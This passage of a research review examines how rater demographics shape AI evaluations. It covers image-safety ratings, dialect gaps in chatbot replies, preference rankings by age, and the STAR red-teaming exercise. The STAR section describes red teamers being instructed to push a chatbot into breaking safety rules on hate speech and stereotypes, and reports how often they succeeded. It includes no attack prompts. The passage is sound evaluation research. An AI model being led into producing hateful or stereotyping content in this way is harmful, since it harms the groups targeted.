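The researchers tested how these gaps affect verdicts by drawing five ratings of each image from one group and five from everyone else, 100 times. They counted the images that were unsafe by the group's average rating but safe by the others' average in at least half of the draws. Of the 450 images chosen for bias, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28, or about 6%, that the other raters passed. Women flagged 9 to 14 more images than men in each category of harm.

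These counts are less stable than the repeated sampling makes them look. Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per image, so repeated draws of five mostly reuse the same people's opinions. A new set of raters might flag different images.

The results of existing safety checks show the difference between kinds of harm more clearly. The table compares the trained raters' majority vote with two automatic classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma.

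| Kind of harm | Images | All three checks said safe | All three said unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 450 | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) |
| Sexually explicit | 300 | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) |
| Violence | 250 | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) |

Measured against the diverse panel's ratings, all three checks missed many bias images. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same ratings, found that trained raters called 25% of images safe that the panel called unsafe. Two choices raised this figure. The researchers used the higher of each rater's two harm scores, and no trained rater had called 366 of the 1,000 images unsafe when they were selected for DIVE. Experts are not always more lenient than the public; in the chatbot study DICES-350, they were usually stricter.

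### Telling dissent from noise

Overall agreement in DIVE was low, at 0.24. The researchers mixed in five harmless images and reviewed suspicious patterns by hand to remove careless raters. One such pattern was choosing "not harmful" more than 35 times, which a careful but tolerant rater could also do. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a study of stereotypes in generated images, took a riskier approach and excluded a rater for disagreement alone. That rater's scores correlated weakly with everyone else's in two rounds, at 0.27 and 0.30.

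*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a group's scores track the severity of harm or only reflect how its members use the scale. One measure equals the probability that a group gives a randomly chosen unsafe image a strictly higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. The other checks whether the share of unsafe images rises with each step up the scale. A group that scores everything one point lower would do worse on the first measure but about the same on the second.

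Compared against the trained raters' labels, Latinx and East Asian groups separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups, but their higher scores were less reliable signs of greater severity. Black groups had the lowest results on both measures when compared with the rest of the crowd, but not when compared with the trained raters. This is good evidence that their disagreement with the crowd was not just carelessness, since random scores would agree with neither. Comparison with trained raters can't confirm objections to images that the safety policy overlooks, which are the objections a developer most needs to check.

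Comments help more with these. One rater objected that an image showed Argentinians living "a stereotypically poor life". A developer can test for this by generating many pictures of Argentinians and counting how often they look poor. But Rastogi and colleagues found comments on only 8.4% of ratings.

### From judgments to service

Neither study observed people using an image generator for their own purposes. As in the medical study, DIVE's raters all judged outputs from one pool, so the gaps it found are in how raters judged the images, not in the quality of service they received. These gaps do suggest that a mostly White panel would pass some images that Black raters find harmful. For bias images, this is mainly evidence of representational harm.

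Hall and colleagues' study comes closer to measuring quality of service. A shopkeeper in Manila who asked for an image of a storefront and got something else would be badly served. But the study's prompts named continents or large regions, and the shopkeeper would more likely ask for a shop in Manila, or just a shop.

The real photographs allow a fairer comparison between regions. Suppose African raters accept 90% of real photographs of Africa and 60% of generated images, while European raters accept 80% and 75% for Europe. Acceptance drops by 30 points for Africa and 5 points for Europe, and comparing these drops would largely cancel out any general difference in strictness between the two groups of raters. Hall and colleagues instead compare local raters with outside raters.

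Automatic measures suggest unequal quality. *DIG in*, an earlier study by Hall and colleagues, found less realistic and less varied images for Africa and West Asia than for Europe. *GeoDiv*, by Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), reports that image generators still often reinforce regional stereotypes. In *Decomposed Evaluations of Geographic Disparities in Text-to-Image Models*, Sureddy and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to particular failures, including stereotyped backgrounds for Africa and difficulty generating modern vehicles there. Their new prompt structure increased the variety of backgrounds by 52% in the worst-served region. Local raters would still need to judge whether the new backgrounds look like places they know.

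## English dialects: a service gap that a shared panel would miss

In the medical and image studies, every group of raters judged outputs from the same pool. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) instead asked speakers of ten varieties of English to rate ChatGPT's replies to messages in their own variety. This design can detect differences in the replies each group of users gets, as well as differences between the raters.

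Fleisig and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to eight varieties of English with its replies to Standard American and Standard British English. For each of the ten varieties, they took about 50 messages from collections of informal writing on everyday subjects such as family news and travel tips. They told the model to reply as if it had received each message.

### Which dialect features survive in the replies

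For Study 1, the researchers chose ten distinctive features of each variety, such as leaving out the verb "be" in Singaporean English ("My uncle staying there"). Two researchers counted these features in the messages and the replies, with almost perfect agreement (alpha of 0.97).

| Variety | Source of messages | Features in messages | Features in replies | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | Reddit posts | 295 | 230 | 78% |
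| Standard British | Reddit posts | 291 | 210 | 72% |
| Indian | Letters | 73 | 12 | 16% |
| Nigerian | Letters | 44 | 5.5 | 13% |
| Kenyan | Letters | 90 | 9 | 10% |
| Irish | Letters | 26 | 1 | 4% |
| African American | Tweets | 63 | 2 | 3% |
| Scottish | Letters | 37 | 1 | 3% |
| Singaporean | Text messages | 40 | 1 | 3% |
| Jamaican | Letters | 51 | 1 | 2% |

The contrast is partly due to the choice of features. The features for the two standard varieties include everyday grammar, such as the -s in "that helps", which almost any reply would contain. Most of the British English features that the model kept are also normal in American English, so the 72% doesn't mean that it wrote British English. British spellings appeared in 45% of the British messages but only about 5% of the replies.

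The model mostly kept vocabulary from the other varieties, often by repeating a word from the message, such as the Kenyan dish *nyama choma*. It rarely kept grammar. For example, Kenyan writers left out an article in 19 messages, and the model did so in one reply. The model kept more features of varieties with more potential speakers, perhaps because the training data contained more writing in those varieties.

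A reply in standard English can still serve a Jamaican user well, and some people would prefer it. One speaker of African American English reported being "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing the dialect. Study 1 therefore describes the model's style without showing whether the service is worse.

### How native speakers rated the replies

Study 2 used three kinds of reply. GPT-3.5 wrote the first with the original instruction and the second with an instruction to match the sender's dialect, formality and tone. GPT-4 wrote the third with the same matching instruction. The study has no GPT-4 replies written without that instruction, so it can't show how GPT-4 responded to these users by default.

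Fleisig and colleagues recruited about 14 speakers of each variety through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. Each person rated twelve replies, six of the first kind and three of each of the other two. At most two people rated each reply, always speakers of the original message's variety. Raters scored nine qualities from 1 to 5. The table shows the differences in average scores, where a plus sign means more of the quality.

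| Quality | Other eight varieties compared with standard ones (GPT-3.5, no imitation) | Effect of telling GPT-3.5 to imitate | GPT-4 compared with GPT-3.5 (both imitating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the message | −9% | −6% | +10% |
| Stereotyping | +19% | +9% | +18% |
| Demeaning content | +25% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Condescension | +15% | Not significant | Not significant |
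| Naturalness | −8% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Respect | +10% | Not significant | Not significant |
| Warmth | Mostly similar | Not significant | +6% |
| Friendliness | Mostly similar | Not significant | +6% |
| Formality | Varied | −14% | −20% |

The percentages are hard to compare because they depend on the starting score. A rise from 1.6 to 2.0 is 25% and a fall from 4.4 to 4.0 is 9%, but each is a change of 0.4 points. Some dialects also differ from the average. Speakers of African American English did not find their replies more stereotyping than speakers of the standard varieties did, and Nigerian raters found theirs slightly more natural.

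Imitating the dialect made GPT-3.5's replies worse in two respects, and the only possible improvement was that they became less formal. GPT-4 seemed to understand the messages better than GPT-3.5 did, even when GPT-3.5 replied without imitation, but raters found GPT-4's imitations more stereotyped. One Singaporean rater called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy".

GPT-4's imitations also had a narrower gap in stereotyping than GPT-3.5's, but only because stereotyping scores rose by 39% for the standard varieties and by 14% for the other eight. A developer who tracked only the gap would record this as progress, although scores got worse for both groups.

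### A gap without a disputed reply

Suppose two speakers of Jamaican English rate every reply to a Jamaican English message, and both always give 3 out of 5 for comprehension. Two Americans rate every reply to an American message, and both always give 4. The averages differ by a full point, but raters of the same reply never disagree, so entropy is 0 for every reply and alpha for the whole set is 1. A developer who reads only disputed replies would miss the gap.

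Real raters are less unanimous, but any disagreement in Study 2 was between two speakers of the same variety. The groups rated different replies, so the group gap, which compares ratings of the same items, can't be calculated. The difference appears only in separate averages for each variety.

A shared panel could easily miss this failure. If all the test messages are in standard English, the test leaves out dialect speakers' requests, much as the panel in region D of the four-region example leaves out the badly served users. Adding Jamaican letters would help only if some raters understood them well enough to notice a misreading. With both the letters and enough Jamaican raters, the failure could appear as a disagreement between groups.

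### Do all groups use the scale in the same way?

A gap between averages can also come from the raters. People in one group may avoid the ends of a scale, or hesitate to criticise a reply that seems well meant. If each group's ratings are off by a constant amount, then

observed gap = (Q_A − Q_B) + (b_A − b_B)

where Q is the true average quality of the replies to a group's messages, and b is how far that group's ratings run above or below the true quality. Study 2 measures only the sum.

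Its results don't fit a single rating habit, though. If speakers of the eight varieties were harsher raters, they should have given lower scores for respect, but they gave higher ones. A habit of choosing high numbers would explain those scores and the higher ones for stereotyping, demeaning content and condescension, but not the lower scores for comprehension and naturalness. A mixture of habits could still account for part of the gap. The form also asked about stereotypes of "the particular type of English used", which may be a strange question for an American reading standard American English.

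The results for imitation are more reliable because the same people rated all three kinds of reply, so a rater's harshness largely cancels out. *Finding A Voice* (2025) has a similar advantage because its raters, students who spoke African American English, compared chatbots that used the dialect with one that used standard English.

A developer can separate the two parts of the gap between groups by adding anchor items, a small set of replies that every group rates. Suppose group A gives its own replies an average of 3.2 and group B gives its own an average of 3.8. On the anchors, they average 3.5 and 3.9. Because both groups rated the same anchors, that 0.4-point difference comes from the raters, and the remaining 0.2 points of the 0.6-point gap come from the service.

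Groups may also spread their ratings over different ranges of the scale. A single mediocre anchor would not reveal this, so the anchors should include both bad and good replies. If group A rates a bad anchor 1.5 and a good one 4.5, while group B rates them 2 and 4, a reply 70% of the way from bad to good gets 3.6 from A and 3.4 from B.

Anchors work better for comprehension than for naturalness. Every group should give a low comprehension score to a reply that plainly gets a date wrong. But the form defined naturalness as sounding like something the rater, or the rater's family or friends, would write. Groups should differ on that, and subtracting the difference would remove part of what the question measures.

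The anchors need checking too. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) gave LLM judges answers known to be right or wrong. On average, the judges scored the right answers 3.91 out of 5 and the wrong ones 2.32 without the answer key, and 4.90 and 1.60 with it. Anyone who relied on the scores given without the key would have mistaken the judges' uncertainty for a tendency to use only a narrow part of the scale.

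Rasch measurement is a more formal method that estimates each item's score separately from the severity of the raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses it to place LLM raters on a hate-speech scale, holding the comments' scores fixed at values from human ratings. The same method could put dialect groups on one scale if they had rated some of the same replies.

Adjusting for raters cannot correct for differences in the messages. One Jamaican message in Study 2 was a family letter, and the model's reply invented the news that Mama was doing all right and that eight named relatives were well. Answering a Reddit post that asks for travel tips requires less invention, so letters may have received worse replies regardless of dialect.

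### The same question in two dialects

Questions with known answers avoid both problems. In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in maths, logic, programming and planning. Other people checked that the rewrites sounded natural and kept all the information, so the correct answers stayed the same.

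GPT-4o solved 83.2% of the problems in standard English and 71.6% in African American English. About four-fifths of the loss came from planning problems, where its score fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. When the researchers asked it to reason step by step, it solved 66.2% of the planning problems in the dialect. The overall score of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 fell much less, from 89.2% to 86.6%.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, repeated the test with eight newer models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning. All sixteen overall scores were 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points lower in African American English. GPT-5.5 with reasoning fell from 91.1% to 88.0%, making about a third more mistakes. That gap is close to o1's in 2024, but the comparison is rough because Yang converted the problems to multiple choice and changed some of them.

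Yang also tested whether the way models split text into chunks contributes to the accuracy gap, since dialect spellings often break into more chunks. Feeding nine smaller models the text one character at a time widened the gap in five and narrowed it in four, which suggests that much of the problem lies in what the models learned during training.

Some other reports of large gaps need more caution. Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, found losses of around 20 points, but they counted only questions that the model had answered correctly in standard English. A model that often guesses will get some answers right by luck and lose them when the wording changes. Google's small Gemma 2B scored 34.1% on one test in both standard and Singaporean English, yet lost 21.6 points on the questions it had first got right, so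 it must have gained about as many correct answers on the questions it had first got wrong.

### Requests that assistants fail to carry out

In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested email assistants with requests that differed only in wording. The table shows the results for gpt-5.6-terra, an OpenAI model. The first row gives success rates with the original wording, and the other rows give changes from those rates in percentage points. An asterisk marks p < 0.05, without correction for the many comparisons.

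| Wording of the request | Answering questions from emails | Using tools in a conversation | Completing email tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8% | 52.7% | 90.7% |
| Indian English | −3.9* | −14.7* | −1.9 |
| Singaporean English | −2.6* | −8.7* | −7.0* |
| Nigerian English | −2.7* | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Black South African English | −2.7* | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect | −3.2* | −22.4* | −10.7* |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9* | −12.2* |

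The dialect gaps vary a lot between tasks, and the conversation test included only 50 conversations. Software wrote the dialect requests by applying grammar rules at the highest setting, so the requests contain more dialect features than most people would use. But Lin and colleagues found that artificial dialect reduced scores less than text by real speakers did. The gaps in the table could therefore be larger or smaller than the ones users experience.

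In both tests that required action, indirect requests hurt the assistants' performance more than any dialect did, and formal requests also led to poor results. In comparisons between letters, tweets and Reddit posts, it is easy to mistake such differences in style for differences in dialect. With both kinds of request, the assistants mainly left out necessary steps. Their replies can still be fluent, so a user who rates a reply may not notice that the work is unfinished.

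Sometimes a single grammatical feature causes much of the gap in service. For *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) asked Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, 30 shopping questions in six varieties of English and four levels of formality. They checked its answers against the product pages. When a question about a product included "is", as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus answered incorrectly 6 times out of 108. When the question left out the verb, Rufus searched for other products instead of answering 25 times out of 36. Leaving out "be" is common in African American and Singaporean English, so fixing this one fault could improve the service for speakers of both.

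### Understanding a dialect and answering in it

The evidence on accuracy is more recent than the evidence on users' ratings. Fleisig's 2026 dissertation reprints the ratings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 unchanged. For newer models, accuracy tests show smaller but persistent gaps, and studies of style show that models still tend to answer in standard English.

De Timmerman (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, had models continue 100 excerpts from real conversations. All the models used less of the dialect than the speakers did. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning was the best at recognising features of African American English but used the fewest of them. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, argue that users should at least be able to choose a reply in their own variety.

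The case for offering responses in a user's dialect is stronger when a model edits or continues the user's own writing. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six models the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five were more likely to continue with "I'm going to stay in my room" than with "Imma stay in my room". The paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful, and other research in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses the dialect.

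## Model rankings: how preferences shift between age groups

The dialect study asked people to score replies to messages in their own variety of English. In HUMAINE, a public ranking of chatbots, people write the messages themselves and say which of two models did better. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) used HUMAINE to see whether different groups prefer different models. Preferences differed most by age, but this does not by itself mean that some age groups get worse service.

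All three authors work for Prolific, which sells researchers access to study participants. According to its *Product Updates*, Prolific also uses its experience with HUMAINE in customer work. The conclusion that unrepresentative samples hide important differences therefore suits its business, although the authors released their data and other researchers have reanalysed the votes. Newer models have since overtaken the 28 in the study. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first in the study, was fifth in a preference ranking in Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a June 2026 follow-up that covers 51 models.

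### Two chatbots, one conversation

Petrova and colleagues recruited 23,404 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom, in 22 overlapping groups: three age bands and four ethnic categories in each country, three political affiliations in the US, and five parties in the UK. A 30-year-old Hispanic Democrat could take part three times, once for each group they belonged to.

Participants chose their own topic and sent each message to two anonymous models side by side, so a follow-up question had to make sense after two different replies. They had to complete at least three turns, and the median conversation had six. About 72% of conversations were requests for information, and health was the most common subject.

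Participants then answered five questions by choosing the better model or a tie. Four questions covered task performance and reasoning, communication style, how smoothly the model adapted to the conversation, and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth was about which model was better overall.

### How the ranking model handles groups

Petrova and colleagues turned these answers into rankings with a hierarchical Bradley–Terry–Davidson model. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula for preference pairs in two ways, by allowing ties and by letting a chatbot's strength vary between groups. For each of the five questions, every chatbot has a global skill θ and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. If u is the sum of the three adjustments that apply to a given rater, chatbot A's advantage over chatbot B is

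η = (θ_A − θ_B) + (u_A − u_B) / √3

Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of three characteristics on the same scale as the effect of one. The probabilities of a win and a tie are then

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where a larger ν means more ties.

Suppose A's global skill is 0.05 higher than B's and ν is 0.22. For a rater with no group adjustments, A wins 47% of the time, B wins 43%, and 10% of comparisons are ties. If the adjustment for people over 55 is −0.1 for A and +0.1 for B, A's advantage η among these raters becomes 0.05 − 0.2/√3, or about −0.065. A then wins 42% of the time and B wins 48%, so B ranks above A even though only about one verdict in twenty has changed.

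Like the multilevel model of chatbot safety ratings, this one uses partial pooling, which pulls the group adjustments towards zero unless the votes support a larger value. This can understate a real difference. Petrova and colleagues then reweight the adjustments to census data, so that each group affects the overall ranking in proportion to its share of the population rather than its share of the participants. A chatbot's final score is its expected number of points from one comparison with each of the other 27, with one point for a win and half a point for a tie.

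The model adds together separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, with no extra term for combinations such as older Asian users. To check this simplification, Petrova and colleagues examined how often people in each combination of groups chose a tie. Depending on the country and the two characteristics, the separate effects could not explain 7% to 50% of the variation in these tie rates. Some British combinations had few observations, such as 26 for Black supporters of Reform UK, so the highest figures may be partly noise.

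### Age moved the ranks most

A chatbot's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places. The average was 1.5 places for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Mistral's Magistral Medium had one of the largest differences in rank between age groups. It ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth, respectively, among those aged 55 and over. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older participants, ranking first among them in both countries.

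Older participants also chose ties more often. On the overall question, the share of ties rose from 9.7% in the youngest group to 12.5% in the oldest. On task performance and reasoning, it rose from 32% to 39%, while on communication style it stayed between 17% and 20% at all ages.

### Close scores make ranks jump

A chatbot can move several places in the ranking because of a very small difference in preference. Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly led the overall ranking, but many of the lower-ranked chatbots were statistically indistinguishable from one another.

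Other rankings have the same weakness. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. Removing two of 57,477 votes changed which model came first. They removed the two most influential votes they could find, and losing two random votes would almost never change the leader, but the result shows how narrow the lead was.

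Splitting votes by group leaves even fewer for each comparison. In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) divided votes from the same website, by then called LMArena, by the language of the request. Preferences differed most between languages for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4. English-language votes favoured Opus 4, while Chinese, Polish and Russian votes favoured Flash. But the Chinese result came from five comparisons, the Russian from ten and the Polish from 17. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a comparison of models on marketing ideas, scores were broadly consistent between the ages of 25 and 64. They shifted more in the younger and older groups, but each of those groups supplied fewer than 200 evaluations.

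HUMAINE's age result is harder to dismiss as chance. Ranks shifted only about half as much between ethnic or political groups as between age groups, even though the comparisons used the same closely scored models and the same statistical model. The most likely explanation is that preferences do differ by age, but only slightly, and that small differences can move a model several ranks when scores are close.

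Prolific's follow-up supports this reading, reporting that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of the differences in how individuals judge, such as whether they favour one model on every quality or trade one quality against another. Yet DeepSeek's models ranked three to four places higher in the US than in the UK. Prolific attributes such shifts to a slight bias in each person's preferences, which adds up over thousands of votes and matters most where neighbouring models are nearly tied. The 1% figure describes how people judge more than which model they choose, so it doesn't directly measure the age effect.

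### What a relative preference leaves out

Even a large and certain difference in rankings between age groups would not establish that one group gets worse service. The table shows three invented cases in which people prefer whichever chatbot handles more of their requests well.

| Case | Younger users: A / B | Older users: A / B | Same ranking? | Equal service? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% / 90% | 90% / 92% | No | Nearly |
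| 2 | 92% / 90% | 62% / 60% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 92% / 90% | 60% / 75% | No | No |

In case 1, HUMAINE would report an age difference because the age groups disagree about which chatbot is better, even though both chatbots serve everyone well. In case 2, it would report no age difference because the groups agree completely, even though both chatbots give older users much worse help. In case 3, it would report an age difference, but the ranking would not show that both chatbots serve older users worse.

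Huang and colleagues note that in the basic Bradley–Terry model, the probability of a win depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not change that probability. If all 28 chatbots became equally less useful to people over 55, the expected result of each comparison and the ranking would therefore stay the same.

People also don't always prefer the better reply to a single request. In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined LMArena votes on mathematical questions with definite answers. When two LLM judges rated one reply right and the other wrong, voters chose the right one only 74% of the time. When both were right, voters still picked a winner 56% of the time. A group may therefore favour a chatbot for its style, even if another gives the group more accurate answers.

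Ties are also hard to interpret. Petrova and colleagues suggest that older people find it harder to tell chatbots apart on basic usefulness. But a participant could choose a tie because both replies were excellent, because both were useless, or because the difference was hard to judge. Only the second reason would point to poor service, and HUMAINE lacks the "both bad" button that LMArena provides for such cases. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions the usual assumption that a tie means two models are equally good. Jung and colleagues cite evidence that ties are especially common on very easy or highly objective requests, so older participants may have chosen more ties because they asked different questions.

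HUMAINE contains one measure of absolute quality. An LLM judge, GPT-4.1, read the conversations and rated whether users had achieved their goals. It gave 92.6% of conversations a 4 or 5 out of 5, which suggests that most participants got useful help. HUMAINE does not break this figure down by age, so it can't show whether older people had more of the lower-rated conversations. The judge could also miss failures that users did not mention. In Prolific's follow-up, participants say how likely they would be to use the winning model again. Comparing their answers by age would help, but would not show how they felt about the losing model.

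Differences in ranking matter to a developer who must choose one chatbot for everybody, because some groups will not get their favourite. Khalaf and colleagues propose using several models instead, each for a set share of requests. They choose the shares to maximise the lowest win rate in any group against any rival. On the LMArena votes, a method that ignored language groups chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, while theirs also used DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On HUMAINE votes divided by ethnicity, their method raised the lowest group win rates and slightly reduced the highest. The guaranteed win rate can never exceed 50%, and it only compares models with each other, so the mix could win half its comparisons in a group even if every available model served that group badly.

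### Persuasive debates: a ranking that most groups shared

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, August 2026) found much more agreement between groups. The researchers staged 192 debates about British government policy. The debaters were 13 computer science students and nine systems built from GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Some of the systems divided the work among several agents or looked up arguments in a database.

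Robinson and colleagues also recruited their raters, 3,234 people in the UK, through Prolific. Each rater compared three pairs of short debate excerpts and said which speaker was more persuasive. The researchers fitted a separate Bradley–Terry ranking for each demographic group and measured its distance from the overall ranking. The table gives that distance as the average number of places a debater moved.

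| Group | Raters | Average shift, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,860 | 0.5 |
| Men | 1,365 | 1.0 |
| Left-leaning | 1,591 | 0.6 |
| Centre-leaning | 1,194 | 0.6 |
| Right-leaning | 447 | 1.9 |
| Aged 18–30 | 774 | 0.8 |
| Aged 31–40 | 981 | 1.1 |
| Aged 41–50 | 679 | 1.5 |
| Aged 51–60 | 475 | 1.4 |
| Aged 61–70 | 265 | 1.7 |
| Aged over 70 | 58 | 3.4 |

Individual raters often disagreed, with a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.188. Most of that disagreement evidently did not follow demographic lines, because it largely averaged out within each group. The shifts in model rankings grow with age, but the older groups are also smaller, and smaller groups produce less stable rankings. Robinson and colleagues did not test how far the ranks would move by chance, and they treat the age pattern as a hypothesis for larger studies to test.

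This agreement does not show that the raters were right, because groups can share a preference for fluent arguments over sound ones. All nine AI systems ranked above every student for persuasiveness, but students took five of the top ten places, including first, in a second ranking based on who won the debates under formal rules of argument. That ranking is not a reliable standard either, since each AI system judged for itself whether it had conceded, and one that failed to concede when it should have could rank too high.

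### Why the two studies differ

The difference between the two studies is smaller once the number of competitors is taken into account. If an age group ranked the competitors at random, the average shift would be about 9.3 places among HUMAINE's 28 chatbots and 7.3 among the 22 debaters. HUMAINE's shift of 2.8 places is 30% of its random figure, and the average of 1.65 places across the debate study's six age groups is 23% of its own. Partial pooling should also narrow the gap, because it pulls HUMAINE's group rankings towards the overall one, while Robinson and colleagues fitted each group separately.

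Some of the remaining difference probably comes from how evenly matched the competitors were. HUMAINE compared leading chatbots that were often nearly tied, while the debate study mixed AI systems with students of very uneven ability. If every group ranked all the AI systems as more persuasive than all the students, but ordered each set at random, the average shift would fall from 7.3 places to 3.8. Most groups' rankings shifted by less than two places, so the groups must also have agreed on some of the order within the sets, but the wide gap between AI systems and students made similar rankings easier to reach.

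The two studies also gave raters different tasks. In the debate study, raters read other people's arguments on one subject and judged a single quality. HUMAINE's participants judged replies to questions they had chosen themselves, so their rankings could reflect their needs as well as their tastes. For example, someone who wants advice about medication and someone who wants help with a spreadsheet may prefer different chatbots, even if they would agree about any particular reply.

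Rankings change with the subject. Jung and colleagues found that LMArena's ranking for home maintenance had a correlation above 0.93 with the overall ranking, but the correlation for data processing was only 0.60. No Claude model was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. If older and younger participants asked about different subjects in HUMAINE, some of the difference between their rankings could arise because chatbots are better at some subjects than others. Comparing age groups within one subject would show how much of the difference remains. Any part that disappeared could still matter for quality of service, because a chatbot that is weak on the subjects older people ask about serves them worse, even if people of all ages would judge its replies the same way.

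## Red teaming: matched raters and a third opinion

HUMAINE's participants chose their own topics. In red teaming, where people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, the organisers can assign the topics. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a red-teaming exercise from Google DeepMind, also controlled who judged the results.

In January 2024, 225 red teamers held 8,360 conversations with a company chatbot, and 286 people rated or arbitrated them. About 200 people did both jobs, but nobody saw the same conversation twice. All 313 participants lived in the United States. The conversations averaged about 16 turns.

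### Instructions assembled at random

Software generated each red teamer's instructions from a template. The instructions specified which rule from the company's safety policy to try to make the chatbot break, how hard to push, and what situation to act out, such as looking for information or entertainment. Red teamers picked the topic themselves or accepted a random suggestion. For the rules on hate speech and discriminatory stereotypes, the template also named a target group, which could be a race, a gender or a combination such as Asian women. Random instructions can also reach subjects that nobody has complained about, whereas failure-based red teaming, which Pfohl and colleagues used for medical answers, starts from replies that raters have already objected to.

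Red teamers who choose their own targets tend to return to familiar or easy ones. Weidinger and colleagues compared about 4,000 STAR conversations with samples from two earlier exercises with more open-ended instructions, one by Anthropic and one at the DEF CON hacker conference. They sorted the conversations into 20 clusters by subject. The three clusters about racism, demographic hate and bias contained 51% of STAR's conversations, 15% of Anthropic's and 7% of DEF CON's. This shows that STAR's instructions steered people towards the intended subjects, but not that STAR covered more subjects overall.

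The comparison also included conversations in which real users had flagged a problem. About 30% of these fell in a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with only 1% of STAR's conversations. STAR therefore provides a lot of evidence on how the chatbot treats certain groups when red teamers attack it, but very little on whether it gives those groups good everyday help.

### What matched raters noticed

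Demographic matching assigns outputs about a group, or meant for it, to raters who belong to that group. Two raters judged each STAR conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't break the rule", and explained their ratings. When the red teamer had targeted Black women, both raters were normally Black women. Medical professionals rated conversations about medical rules, and fact-checkers rated those about public debate. Weidinger and colleagues regard the experience of being stereotyped as a similar kind of expertise.

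To test the effect of matching, they gave some conversations to raters from outside the targeted group. The table shows how often raters inside and outside the group said the chatbot had definitely or probably broken the rule.

| Rule | Members of the targeted group | Outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Stereotypes | 44% | 41% |
| Both, according to the paper's table | 45% | 39% |
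| Both, according to its text | 45% | 30% |

The paper gives inconsistent figures for the outsiders' overall rate, and even 39% does not fit its other results. Each conversation tested one rule, and the outsiders' rate was 41% for both rules, so their overall rate should also be 41%. The real gap was therefore probably closer to 4 percentage points than to 15. Of the two rules, only hate speech showed a statistically significant difference.

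The two sides also rated mostly different conversations. In this comparison, 59% of the conversations were rated only by members of the targeted group, 24% only by outsiders, and 17% by both. A group gap can be calculated only for the 17% that both rated.

Some of the difference may come from the instructions. Matched raters read that people in a group are the best judges of harm to it, and that their own answers to a demographic survey made them suitable. Outsiders who did not read this may have been less alert for reasons unrelated to their experience.

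*Activating the Annotator* (Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed, 2026) later tested the effect of such a reminder. In the experiment, 104 people rated ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Half had relevant experience, such as having migrated, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from the others' (p = 0.61). Before rating, 60 of the participants had a short conversation with a language model about their experiences and received a written summary of it. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 for those who went straight to the posts. They also agreed less with one another (alpha 0.066, compared with 0.111), so the conversation did not simply teach everyone the same answer. The study is small and used posts chosen to divide people, but it suggests that recruiting people with relevant experience may not be enough if the task does not bring that experience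 to mind.

The explanations STAR's raters wrote are more useful to a developer than the overall rates. In a sample Weidinger and colleagues read, members of the targeted group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Outsiders seemed more likely to object when the chatbot failed to challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and more likely to cite a refusal or disclaimer as a reason to pass the conversation. The researchers did not count these patterns, but a developer could test each one, for instance by checking how the chatbot responds to flattering generalisations about different groups.

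Matching the red teamers themselves to the group under attack made no clear difference. Weidinger and colleagues expected people to know the stereotypes about their own group especially well, so they assigned half of the attacks on each group to its members. Members got the chatbot to break the assigned rule in 26% of conversations and outsiders in 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

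### Failures specific to race and gender together

Randomizing the instructions lets researchers study several parts of them with the same conversations. Each target group appears with many situations and levels of pressure, so these tend to balance out when researchers compare groups. Researchers can also check whether a particular combination causes problems.

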